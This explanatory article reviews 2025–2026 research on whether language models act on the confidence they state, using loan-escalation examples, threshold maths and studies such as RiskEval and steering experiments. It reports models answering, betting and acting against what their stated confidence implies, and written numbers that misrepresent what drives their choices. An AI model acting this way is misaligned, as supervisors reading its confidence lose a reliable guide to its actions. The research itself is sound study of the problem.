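# Training language models so that their stated confidence governs their actions

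## What does it mean for a stated confidence to govern an action?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state as a number how likely they are to be right. Developers also let them choose whether to answer a question, search for more information, carry out a decision or leave it to a person. Stated confidence governs the action when this choice follows from the number. It often doesn't, even when the number is accurate, and researchers have begun to look for ways to train models so that it does.

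Suppose a lender uses an agent, meaning a language model that acts through other software, to process loan applications. The agent reads an application (credit score, debts, income, the amount requested), predicts whether the lender would approve it, and writes down the probability that this prediction is right. It then either enters the decision in the lender's system or passes the file to a loan officer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models in nearly the same position, using past applications to the company LendingClub, though those models did not write down a probability. Suppose our agent writes 0.6 on a file and still enters the decision itself. Whether the 0.6 influenced that choice is a separate question from whether the choice was a mistake, which depends on how bad an error would be.

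The 0.6 is the agent's stated confidence, which is the probability of being right that a model writes in its output. Some authors call it verbalized confidence. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It rains on about 30% of the days to which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other number. A calibrated loan agent is right on about 60% of the files it marks 0.6. Calibration is a property of many cases together, so it can't be judged from a single file.

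Abstention means declining to answer or act. Escalation is a form of abstention in which the model hands the decision to a person. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers or acts. An agent that decides 70 files out of 100 and escalates the other 30 has a coverage of 70%.

Most attempts to change this behaviour use one of two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the responses its developers want, so that it learns to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can verify, then adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely.

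### The point at which acting pays

Let p be the probability that an answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. The expected payoff of answering is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L,

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds L/(1 + L). That fraction is the decision threshold, the probability of being right above which acting has a higher expected payoff than holding back. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive it in this form.

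With L = 3 the threshold is 3/4. On the file marked 0.6, acting has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the agent should have escalated. On a file marked 0.9 the expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should act. The two payoffs are equal in size because the size of the expected payoff is (1 + L) times the distance between p and the threshold, and both files are 0.15 from it. Wrong decisions near the threshold therefore lose little. Acting at 0.74 loses 0.04 points on average, while acting at 0.3 loses 1.8.

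Two other formulations in the literature give the same threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstentions instead of penalizing errors: a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t. Answering has an expected score of p, so it beats abstaining when p exceeds t. A penalty of L corresponds to an abstention reward of L/(1 + L), which is 0.75 for L = 3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use costs: zero for a correct decision, a positive cost for an escalation, which takes the loan officer's time, and a higher cost for an error. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error, so it beats escalating when p exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, this threshold is also 0.75.

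| Scheme | Right | Hold back | Wrong | Gain from acting at 0.6 | Gain from acting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Abstention reward of 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Error costs four escalations | 0 | −1 | −4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the top row gives the bottom row. Dividing every payoff in the top row by 4 and then adding 0.75 gives the middle row. Neither change affects which option is better on average. A penalty of 3 and a cost ratio of 4 describe the same stakes, because under that penalty a wrong answer scores 4 points below a right one, and abstaining scores 1 point below.

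The derivation assumes that only the average payoff matters and that p is the true probability. A lender that cared mostly about its worst outcomes would need a different rule, as Simeone (2026) shows in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. If the agent overstates p by 0.1, a cut-off of 0.75 lets through files on which its chance of being right is as low as 65%, each at an expected loss of up to 0.4 points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for an agent using the optimal threshold, expected cost rises with the size of this bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

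Calibration removes the bias, and Simeone proves that an agent that treats a calibrated number as the true probability does at least as well, on average, as it would under any other rule that uses only that number. To be usable, though, the number also has to differ between easy and hard cases. An agent that is right on 78% of all files and writes 0.78 on every one of them is perfectly calibrated. But it decides every file if the threshold is 0.75 and none if the threshold is 0.8, and no threshold lets it pick out the files that a person ought to see.

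### Writing the threshold into the prompt

All of this assumes that the model is given L. Usually it isn't, and most tests that developers use to compare models set L to zero. Grading by accuracy gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know". The threshold is then also zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. In their example, a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that signals its uncertainty correctly.

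A 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a real example of such a pair. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer almost none. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

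The incentive is the same when the grade serves as a training signal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has used right-or-wrong rewards, which do not penalize guessing. To fix this, they add a scoring rule, a formula that scores the stated probability against the outcome.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the question instead. In their 2025 preprint, each test item includes an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, and gives the scoring as the reason: a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The number t is a confidence target, and the model should give an answer only if that answer's probability of being right exceeds it. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint lists the middle penalty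 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The *Nature* version calls such questions "open rubric" and mostly states the rule as a reward for abstaining.

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done the same. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty rule, and that mainstream benchmarks should use it, not only special tests for false statements. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model has no way to determine how often it should abstain, and whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty chosen. Once the prompt states the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold. The two models compared on SimpleQA show how much of an apparent difference in knowledge can come from how often the models abstain. When both were given a prompt stating that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped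 declining to answer and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom put a confidence threshold in their requests. That matters less for the loan agent, since a lender can estimate the cost of a bad decision and write the figure into the agent's instructions once. The proposal also doesn't ask the model to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that abstains when its chance of being right falls below the threshold, and an auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. A model could pass that audit without ever stating a confidence, or while stating confidences unrelated to its choices. The audit therefore doesn't show whether stated confidence governs action, which is the more important question for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its numbers.

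### Accuracy, correlation and dependence

Saying that the loan agent "knows when it is unsure" could mean that its stated confidence is accurate, that its actions correlate with its stated confidence, or that its actions depend on its stated confidence. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Suppose an agent handles 100 files. It states a confidence of 0.6 on 50 of them and is right on 30, and it states 0.9 on the other 50 and is right on 45. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and informative, but it acts on every file, so its actions neither correlate with its confidence nor depend on it. If each right decision earns 1 point and each error loses 3, the agent scores zero, the same as if it had escalated every file. Escalating only the files marked 0.6 would have earned it 30 points. Kalai and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model answers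 every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time. It has no calibration error, but it still gives the user only false answers.

Actual models show a milder mismatch between stated confidence and action. Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them answer or abstain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was reasonably well calibrated, with its stated confidence differing from its actual accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. But only 57% of its choices to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied under the penalty.

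It is harder to spot when an agent's actions correlate with its stated confidence but don't depend on it. Suppose the agent has learned to escalate any file that lacks proof of income, and has separately learned to state low confidence on such files. Escalated files will then have lower confidence than the rest, as they would if confidence governed the choice. But if we change the stated confidence from 0.6 to 0.95 before the agent chooses, it still escalates, because the missing document caused both the low number and the escalation. The correlation holds only while the shared cause is present. A suspicious payslip, for example, may lower the number without triggering an escalation. If the number and the action merely share a cause, training the agent to state better-calibrated confidence need not change its decisions.

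An action depends on a stated confidence if changing the number, with everything else held fixed, would change the action. Showing this requires an intervention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Kumaran and colleagues (2026) with evidence that confidence causally drives abstention in one model. However, Wang and colleagues point out that a model may have an internal estimate that fits its decisions better than the number it writes. Its choices could then be sensible while the written number misleads readers. For a stated confidence to govern an action, the action has to follow the written number, or at least the same estimate that the number reports.

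An agent can make bad decisions even when its actions depend on its stated confidence. For example, an agent that states 0.95 confidence for every file and follows a threshold of 0.75 will act on every file, including the ones it gets wrong.

### What following a threshold requires

Moon calls a model threshold-compliant if it answers whenever it puts its own chance of being right above the stated threshold, and abstains otherwise. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Moon argues that following the rule is useful for a language model only if several conditions hold at once.

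Holding back must be an available action. If the lender's software accepts only "approve" or "decline", the agent cannot escalate a file, whatever confidence it states. But offering the option can itself have a large effect, which is easy to misread. In the small open models that Moon tested, naming "I abstain" as a permitted reply changed how often they abstained far more than raising the threshold did. An agent that starts escalating 90 of 100 files once it has the option has become more cautious, but it may be ignoring the threshold, and it may be escalating the wrong files.

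The model must also have a usable estimate of its chance of being right by the time it chooses. By the argument above, usable estimates are close to calibrated and separate the files the model will get right from those it will get wrong. A language model writes its output in order, so a number written after the decision cannot have influenced it, although an internal estimate behind the number could have.

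Finally, the model must apply the stated threshold to that estimate. An agent that always escalates files below 0.5 bases its actions on its estimates, but it fails when the lender asks for 0.75, because it still acts on the file it marked 0.6. Nobody can observe the model's own probability directly, so Moon tests two consequences of compliance that hold if the model's beliefs stay the same while the threshold changes. Coverage must not rise as the threshold goes up, and the model must not answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. These checks can catch violations, but a model can pass both without following the rule, for example by acting on every file at every threshold.

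## Do models act on the confidence they state without special training?

In most published tests, models act only loosely on the confidence they state. They bet against their own forecasts, skip searches they needed, and answer questions when their stated confidence implies that they should abstain. Researchers call this the belief-action gap, meaning a model's tendency to choose actions that its stated or measured beliefs do not support. The gap varies widely between models and prompts, and one recent test found little of it in the strongest models it covered.

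### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, which they call RiskEval. They told each model the penalty L for a wrong answer and asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They varied L from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold L/(1 + L) from 9% to 99%, but the models had to work out the threshold themselves. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond, and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions that most of the models usually got wrong). The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning.

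Let c be the stated confidence. The two main measures are

policy consistency = share of questions on which the model answers if c ≥ L/(1 + L) and abstains if not,

normalized regret = mean over all questions of m × |c − L/(1 + L)|,

where m is 1 if the model made the choice that its own confidence argues against, and 0 otherwise. Normalized regret is the expected loss divided by 1 + L, which keeps the largest penalties from swamping the rest. A model that states 0.5 and still answers under a penalty of 10 has a normalized regret of 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 on that question.

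The models' abstention rates barely changed when the penalty for a wrong answer rose a thousandfold. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is appropriate because the chance of being right doesn't depend on the penalty. Policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5, then dropped sharply on the two harder question sets. A model that ignored the penalty and answered every question would produce the same curve, because answering is nearly always the right choice at a confidence threshold of 9% and rarely the right choice at 99%.

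The table shows average scores for three of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties (L) of 10 and above. Scores are points divided by 1 + L, so a model that always abstains scores 0, and one that always answers scores its accuracy minus the threshold. The last column is the score each model would have had if software had decided whether it answered by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold.

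| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score, own choices | Score, outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano gains the most from the outside rule, mainly because the rule makes it abstain. Its average confidence was far below every threshold in this range, yet it answered most of the questions. Even with the rule, none of the ten models scored above 0 on this exam, which is the score a program would get by abstaining on every question.

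Qwen3-Next has the best consistency and the lowest regret of the three, but also the worst score. Its stated confidence was close to the thresholds, so its decisions to answer look nearly reasonable given that confidence, but the confidence was about 80 percentage points too high. Consistency and regret measure how well a choice fits the stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate, so an overconfident model can do well on both.

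GPQA Diamond gives cleaner evidence because several models were fairly well calibrated on it. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was within about 9 points of its accuracy on average, yet only 16% of its choices matched what that confidence implied. For GPT-5-nano, the figure was 0.5%. The outside rule would have raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.181 to +0.007, slightly better than never answering. The rule can also lower scores when stated confidence is too low. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, below its actual accuracy, and the rule reduced its score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425.

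Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt, telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer and to abstain if it wasn't high enough. Abstention, regret and consistency hardly changed. They conclude that the models have a deep habit of answering, but the prompts may also be partly responsible. Both versions ask the model to provide its best answer, and both ask for the answer before the confidence, so a model that doesn't reason first states its confidence too late to affect the choice. Not knowing the exact threshold is a weaker explanation, since a model doesn't need the formula to see that a 50% chance of being right is too low when an error loses 100 points.

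Moon cites a case study in which four frontier models did abstain more often as the required confidence rose. But at required confidences of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Answering an exam question is an unusual kind of action, and a model trained on thousands of exams may answer out of habit. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between confidence and action in three other settings. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small, all older than the best models of 2026. They measured confidence and behaviour in separate conversations. They measured confidence in up to three ways: the number the model states; P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer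 is correct; and the share of 100 repeated answers that agree with its main one.

The first setting was a prediction market. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could bet sensibly, using a fair coin that the market priced at 25% or 75% for heads. A model with $100 that maximizes expected winnings should put all of it on the underpriced side. One with logarithmic utility, which weighs gains and losses in proportion to its wealth, should bet a third of it, or (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25). GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the exact optimum every time. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always chose the right side but sometimes the wrong amount. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of four cases, so its later results are weak evidence about its beliefs.

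The real bets were on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. The prompt gave the market's probability and told the model to form its own estimate and bet accordingly. Across all conditions, each model bet on the side favoured by its elicited confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum than no bet would have been.

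Deference to the market doesn't explain this, because a forecaster who moves partway toward the market price will bet less but on the same side. Noise might explain part of it, since the direction test treats a belief one point from the price the same as a belief forty points away. But the models mostly chose the same side whether the prompt specified linear or logarithmic utility, with a correlation of about 0.9, so something stable other than the confidence that Pal and colleagues elicited was guiding the bets.

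In the second setting, models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool. The prompt said the tool was reliably correct and should be used only when the model was unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model answered without searching, which let them avoid assuming a threshold for being unsure. A model that searches less whenever it is more confident scores +1. Most scores were positive but well short of 1, and Mistral's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its searches.

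In the third setting, the user told the model that its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether the model kept it. A sensible model should give way more readily on answers it doubts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so fairly reliably, with average rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.88 across four question sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44, and its correlation was slightly negative on graduate-level science questions. The experiment measured confidence with P(True) and repeated sampling, so its results bear only indirectly on the number a model writes.

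Prompting may make models more consistent. When Pal and colleagues measured confidence by sampling, asking the three open models to add a percentage to their answers raised their consistency by 0.19, and explicitly telling them to hold on to confident beliefs raised it by 0.12. Both gains were much smaller when confidence was measured with P(True).

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the three settings, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task accuracy and consistency. The individual correlations for calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, and each was based on at most seven models, so even a correlation of 0.7 could arise by chance. Calibration may still matter, but a good calibration score is not enough to infer that a model will behave consistently.

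### When the number and the choice come in one reply

Pal and colleagues may have compared two different states of a model, since the betting conversation contained a market price and the other conversation didn't. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked for the decision and the probability together. The questions were close to coin flips, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. Each of twelve models could predict the direction for the client and give a probability, search the web, or decline to answer because nobody can know.

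The models made a call 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a full display of technical indicators, the statistics that traders compute from past prices. Their stated probabilities changed far less, with the average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

Models also made calls about as often when the figures in the display were wrong. In a second experiment with 24 other market events, they made a call 24.5% of the time when they saw the price and a couple of indicators, and 37.6% of the time when they saw the full display. Aggarwal then kept the asset's name but replaced every figure with one from another date, keeping the figures consistent with one another so that no arithmetic could expose the swap. The models still made a call 36.8% of the time. They weren't confused by the displays either. When asked something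 they could determine from the display, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, they almost always answered and were almost never wrong.

Three features of the study limit what it can show. The prompt asked for a probability only from models that chose to make a call, so the near-constant average appears to compare about 30 calls on bare questions with about 260 on full displays. The prompt also set no penalty for a wrong call, so no threshold defines the correct choice, and a call of 52% on a coin flip is a fairly honest answer. If we count only calls at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with the full display is 7.5%. Finally, the effect of the invented data came almost entirely from three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5), whose call rate rose from 1.4% with the sparse display to 40.3% with either full one. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 nearly always made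 calls. Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-plus never did in that experiment, although most of Qwen3.7-plus's replies were unreadable. The invented data had only a weak effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

Instructions worked much better here than in RiskEval. When the prompt told the models to classify the question as knowable or not before choosing, the rate of calls with the full display fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. Models made a call in only 4 of the 910 cases where they had classified the question as unknowable. Instructions may have worked better than in RiskEval because the judgment now came before the choice, or because "nobody can know this" implies one action while "60%" does not.

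An agent can also have the opposite problem, where its stated confidence is high enough to justify an action but is wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, invented a chess variant in which a player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn the model chose a move and stated probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares to which it had given a probability above one half, and the royal piece was there only once. The other models did better on small samples: 2 of 14 for GPT-5-mini, 7 of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash (4 of 10 with a larger reasoning budget) and 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

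These figures describe calibration at the moment of acting. Joshi treats consistency between belief and action as a separate matter, and the evidence on it is harder to interpret. On turns where Flash-Lite named at least two candidate squares and captured something, 73.6% of the captures were on squares it had not named. Those captures could still be good chess, because players take pieces for many reasons. Scoring only the result can also count a lucky capture as a success. In one game, the model put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the royal piece happened to be there.

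Locating the royal piece may also have been close to impossible. Joshi found no predictor, not even a purpose-built tracker, that reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. Even if the model could not have found the piece, it should not have stated probabilities above one half. A rule of the form "act if confidence exceeds 0.5" would have accepted such a probability in error 61 times.

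### Is the stated number what the model believes?

The main objection to all this evidence, which Wang and colleagues raise about their own test, is that the model may act sensibly on an internal estimate and merely report it badly. The distinction hardly matters to a loan officer who supervises an agent by reading its stated confidence, because the numbers are a poor guide to what the agent will do either way. But a developer needs to know whether to fix how the model reports its confidence or how it makes decisions.

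Wang and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they can show that the written number held useful information that the model did not use in its choice, most clearly on GPQA Diamond. Aggarwal's classification experiment shows something similar for a judgment in words. The objection does not apply to Joshi's main result, which compares the written number with a logged fact and does not depend on what the model really believed.

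Pal and colleagues used several measures of confidence so that the result wouldn't depend on one, and the gap between confidence and action appeared with each. But the measures disagreed, so they cannot all be the belief behind the behaviour. Pal and colleagues find this objection convincing and suggest judging methods of eliciting confidence partly by how well they predict action. They add that a model may have no fixed internal confidence and may work out something different each time.

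In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game with hidden information. In the simplest, the model repeatedly picks A or B against an opponent who plays each letter with a fixed probability, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all previous rounds. To play well, the model has to estimate the opponent's probabilities and pick the letter with the higher expected payoff. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to recover the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activations just before it chose. They also asked the model for the same estimate in words.

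They describe failures both in forming beliefs from observations and in acting on those beliefs. In four of five tasks, the probes recovered hidden facts about the game more accurately than the models' own reports did. But the decoded estimates got worse when a task needed several steps of inference, and they responded too little to new evidence over a long game. The models also failed to act on these estimates. In the A-or-B games, always choosing the best response to the decoded estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama's play achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice, whereas best responses to its decoded estimate would have achieved nearly all of it. Part of the shortfall came from a bias toward the letter A. The models often chose A with a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action, but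 they were much less decisive when B was better.

Sobotka and colleagues accept that a model does not necessarily believe the information a probe can extract from it. They define an internal belief as the most accurate information that a linear probe can decode, and they claim only that the model's activations contained enough information to play much better than it did. The gap also appeared when they used the models' verbal estimates, which need no probe. They tested whether the decoded direction affects behaviour by activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations. In the A-or-B games, steering moved play toward the intended strategy in roughly 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, so the direction has some influence, though a weak one.

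The prompt in those games demanded a single letter and nothing else, which gave the models no room to write out any reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured what reasoning changes. They had gpt-oss-20b walk through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. From its activations they decoded a belief about its position and the state of the door and key, and from its past moves they inferred how much it valued each position. Their measure of the gap is

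gap = value of the best action given the belief − value of the chosen action given the belief.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The actions came closer to the decoded belief even though that belief became less precise. The probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, when chance among four moves is 25%. In three cases they present as illustrations, the model correctly reported in a separate query that a direction was blocked but still tried to move that way.

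### Stronger models

Several of the models above are old or small, and the gap seems to narrow as models improve. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. The most favourable evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The tests covered 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result.

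Each model faced every case sixteen times under different prompts. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, the degree of belief, produces all sixteen replies. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes follows

log-odds(yes) = a + b × log-odds(z),

with a and b fitted separately for each prompt and b always positive. The model is as likely to say yes as no where the log-odds of z equal −a/b, and this point is the threshold it actually uses. The method handles the objection about real belief by treating the stated probability as one noisy reading of z among many.

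For the most capable models, z inferred from some replies predicted the others well. Given one case that got a yes and one that got a no, z ranked the two correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of that improvement over chance, but for much less in weak models.

Smolin and Wilder also compared the thresholds the models used with the ones they were told to use. They described the same stakes in three ways: as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. If missing a real case is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), so r = 4 gives 20%. They plotted thresholds for three models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to the instructed values than Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 4B under all three descriptions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the prompt called the decision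 a bet. This may partly explain why the older models in Pal and colleagues' market bet so erratically.

This is good evidence that some recent models make decisions that fit the probabilities they state. It does not overturn RiskEval's findings, because the tests differ in two ways. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, whereas the models in RiskEval failed at thresholds above 90%. Smolin and Wilder's decisions also concerned events in the world, and none required a model to withhold its own answer. Greater capability does not guarantee that a model will withhold its answer when it should, as Aggarwal's results show. On another set of unpredictable questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, with full displays, Claude Opus 4.8 made a call 86% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both did so every time.

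Smolin and Wilder's result is also a correlation. The model gave its decision and its probability in response to separate prompts, so it had not written the probability down before it chose, and the same underlying estimate could have produced both. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence has a causal effect on whether a model abstains.

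## Does the stated number cause the action?

Confidence can affect an action even if the written number does not. When the loan agent writes 0.6 on a file and then escalates the file, the 0.6 may have caused the escalation, one internal estimate may have produced both, or the two may have had separate causes.

All three explanations fit the same record, but they differ about what happens when someone intervenes.

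| What links the number and the action | Edit the written number | Change the signal behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| The number drives the action | The action changes | Both change |
| One internal signal produces both | The action stays the same | Both change |
| Each has its own source | The action stays the same | Only the number changes |

To distinguish the top two rows, an experimenter has to hold the stated number fixed or hide it from the model. Changing the internal signal alone isn't enough, because the change could still affect the action through the number. A mixture is also possible, in which an agent weighs the number in its text against an estimate it still holds internally.

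### An experiment in four phases

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and four co-authors, never shows the models their confidence number. The team gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as four-option multiple choice, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In the first phase the models had to pick an option, and the team recorded two measures of confidence. The answer probability was the model's output probability for the option it chose, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The stated confidence came from a separate pass, in which the model saw the question and its own answer and picked one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

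The second phase added abstention as a fifth option, with a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all questions in the first phase. When its answer probability in the first phase was 0.1 higher, its chance of abstaining in the second was about 12 percentage points lower. In standardized terms, this effect was roughly ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty or of how easily a search could find relevant text.

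The third phase used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B. The team took the model's average activations on 25 questions where it clearly preferred a real option to abstaining, and subtracted the average on 25 questions where the preference was narrow. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence push.

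The team also ran a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it could have taken. It attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstention to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule connecting confidence to abstention. The 67% is less informative than it looks. The team measured the shift as

change in the highest probability of a real option − change in the probability of abstaining,

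and Gemma always gave its most probable reply. It therefore abstained when abstaining was more probable than every real option, which makes the supposed intermediate step nearly the same thing as the outcome. The steering vector has a related weakness. Because it contrasts strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining, it may carry a plain inclination to abstain as well as doubt about the answer.

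In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to judge silently how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer only if that probability was above T percent. T ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Leaving out a small term for question difficulty, the team fitted

log-odds(abstain) = a + b × T − c × C,

where C is the answer probability from the first phase, as a percentage. The ratio c/b is the number of points of threshold that one point of confidence offsets, and it equals 1 for a model that follows the instruction. Such a model would also switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80% when its confidence is 80%.

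| Model | Abstention in phase two | c/b | Threshold at which it abstains half the time when 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 0.66 | 54% |

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose and less as their confidence rose. DeepSeek came closest to the instruction on both measures, but followed it only loosely. At 80% confidence, the fitted curve implies that it abstains about 29% of the time under a 40% threshold and 65% under a 100% threshold. Under the instruction, it should abstain 0% and 100% of the time, respectively.

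Gemma's result also depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

### Predicting an action without causing it

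Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the team accounted for the answer probability. It can't have caused the abstention, because it wasn't included in the prompts that offered the choice to abstain. Whatever produced the stated confidence in one pass must also have influenced the choice to abstain in the other.

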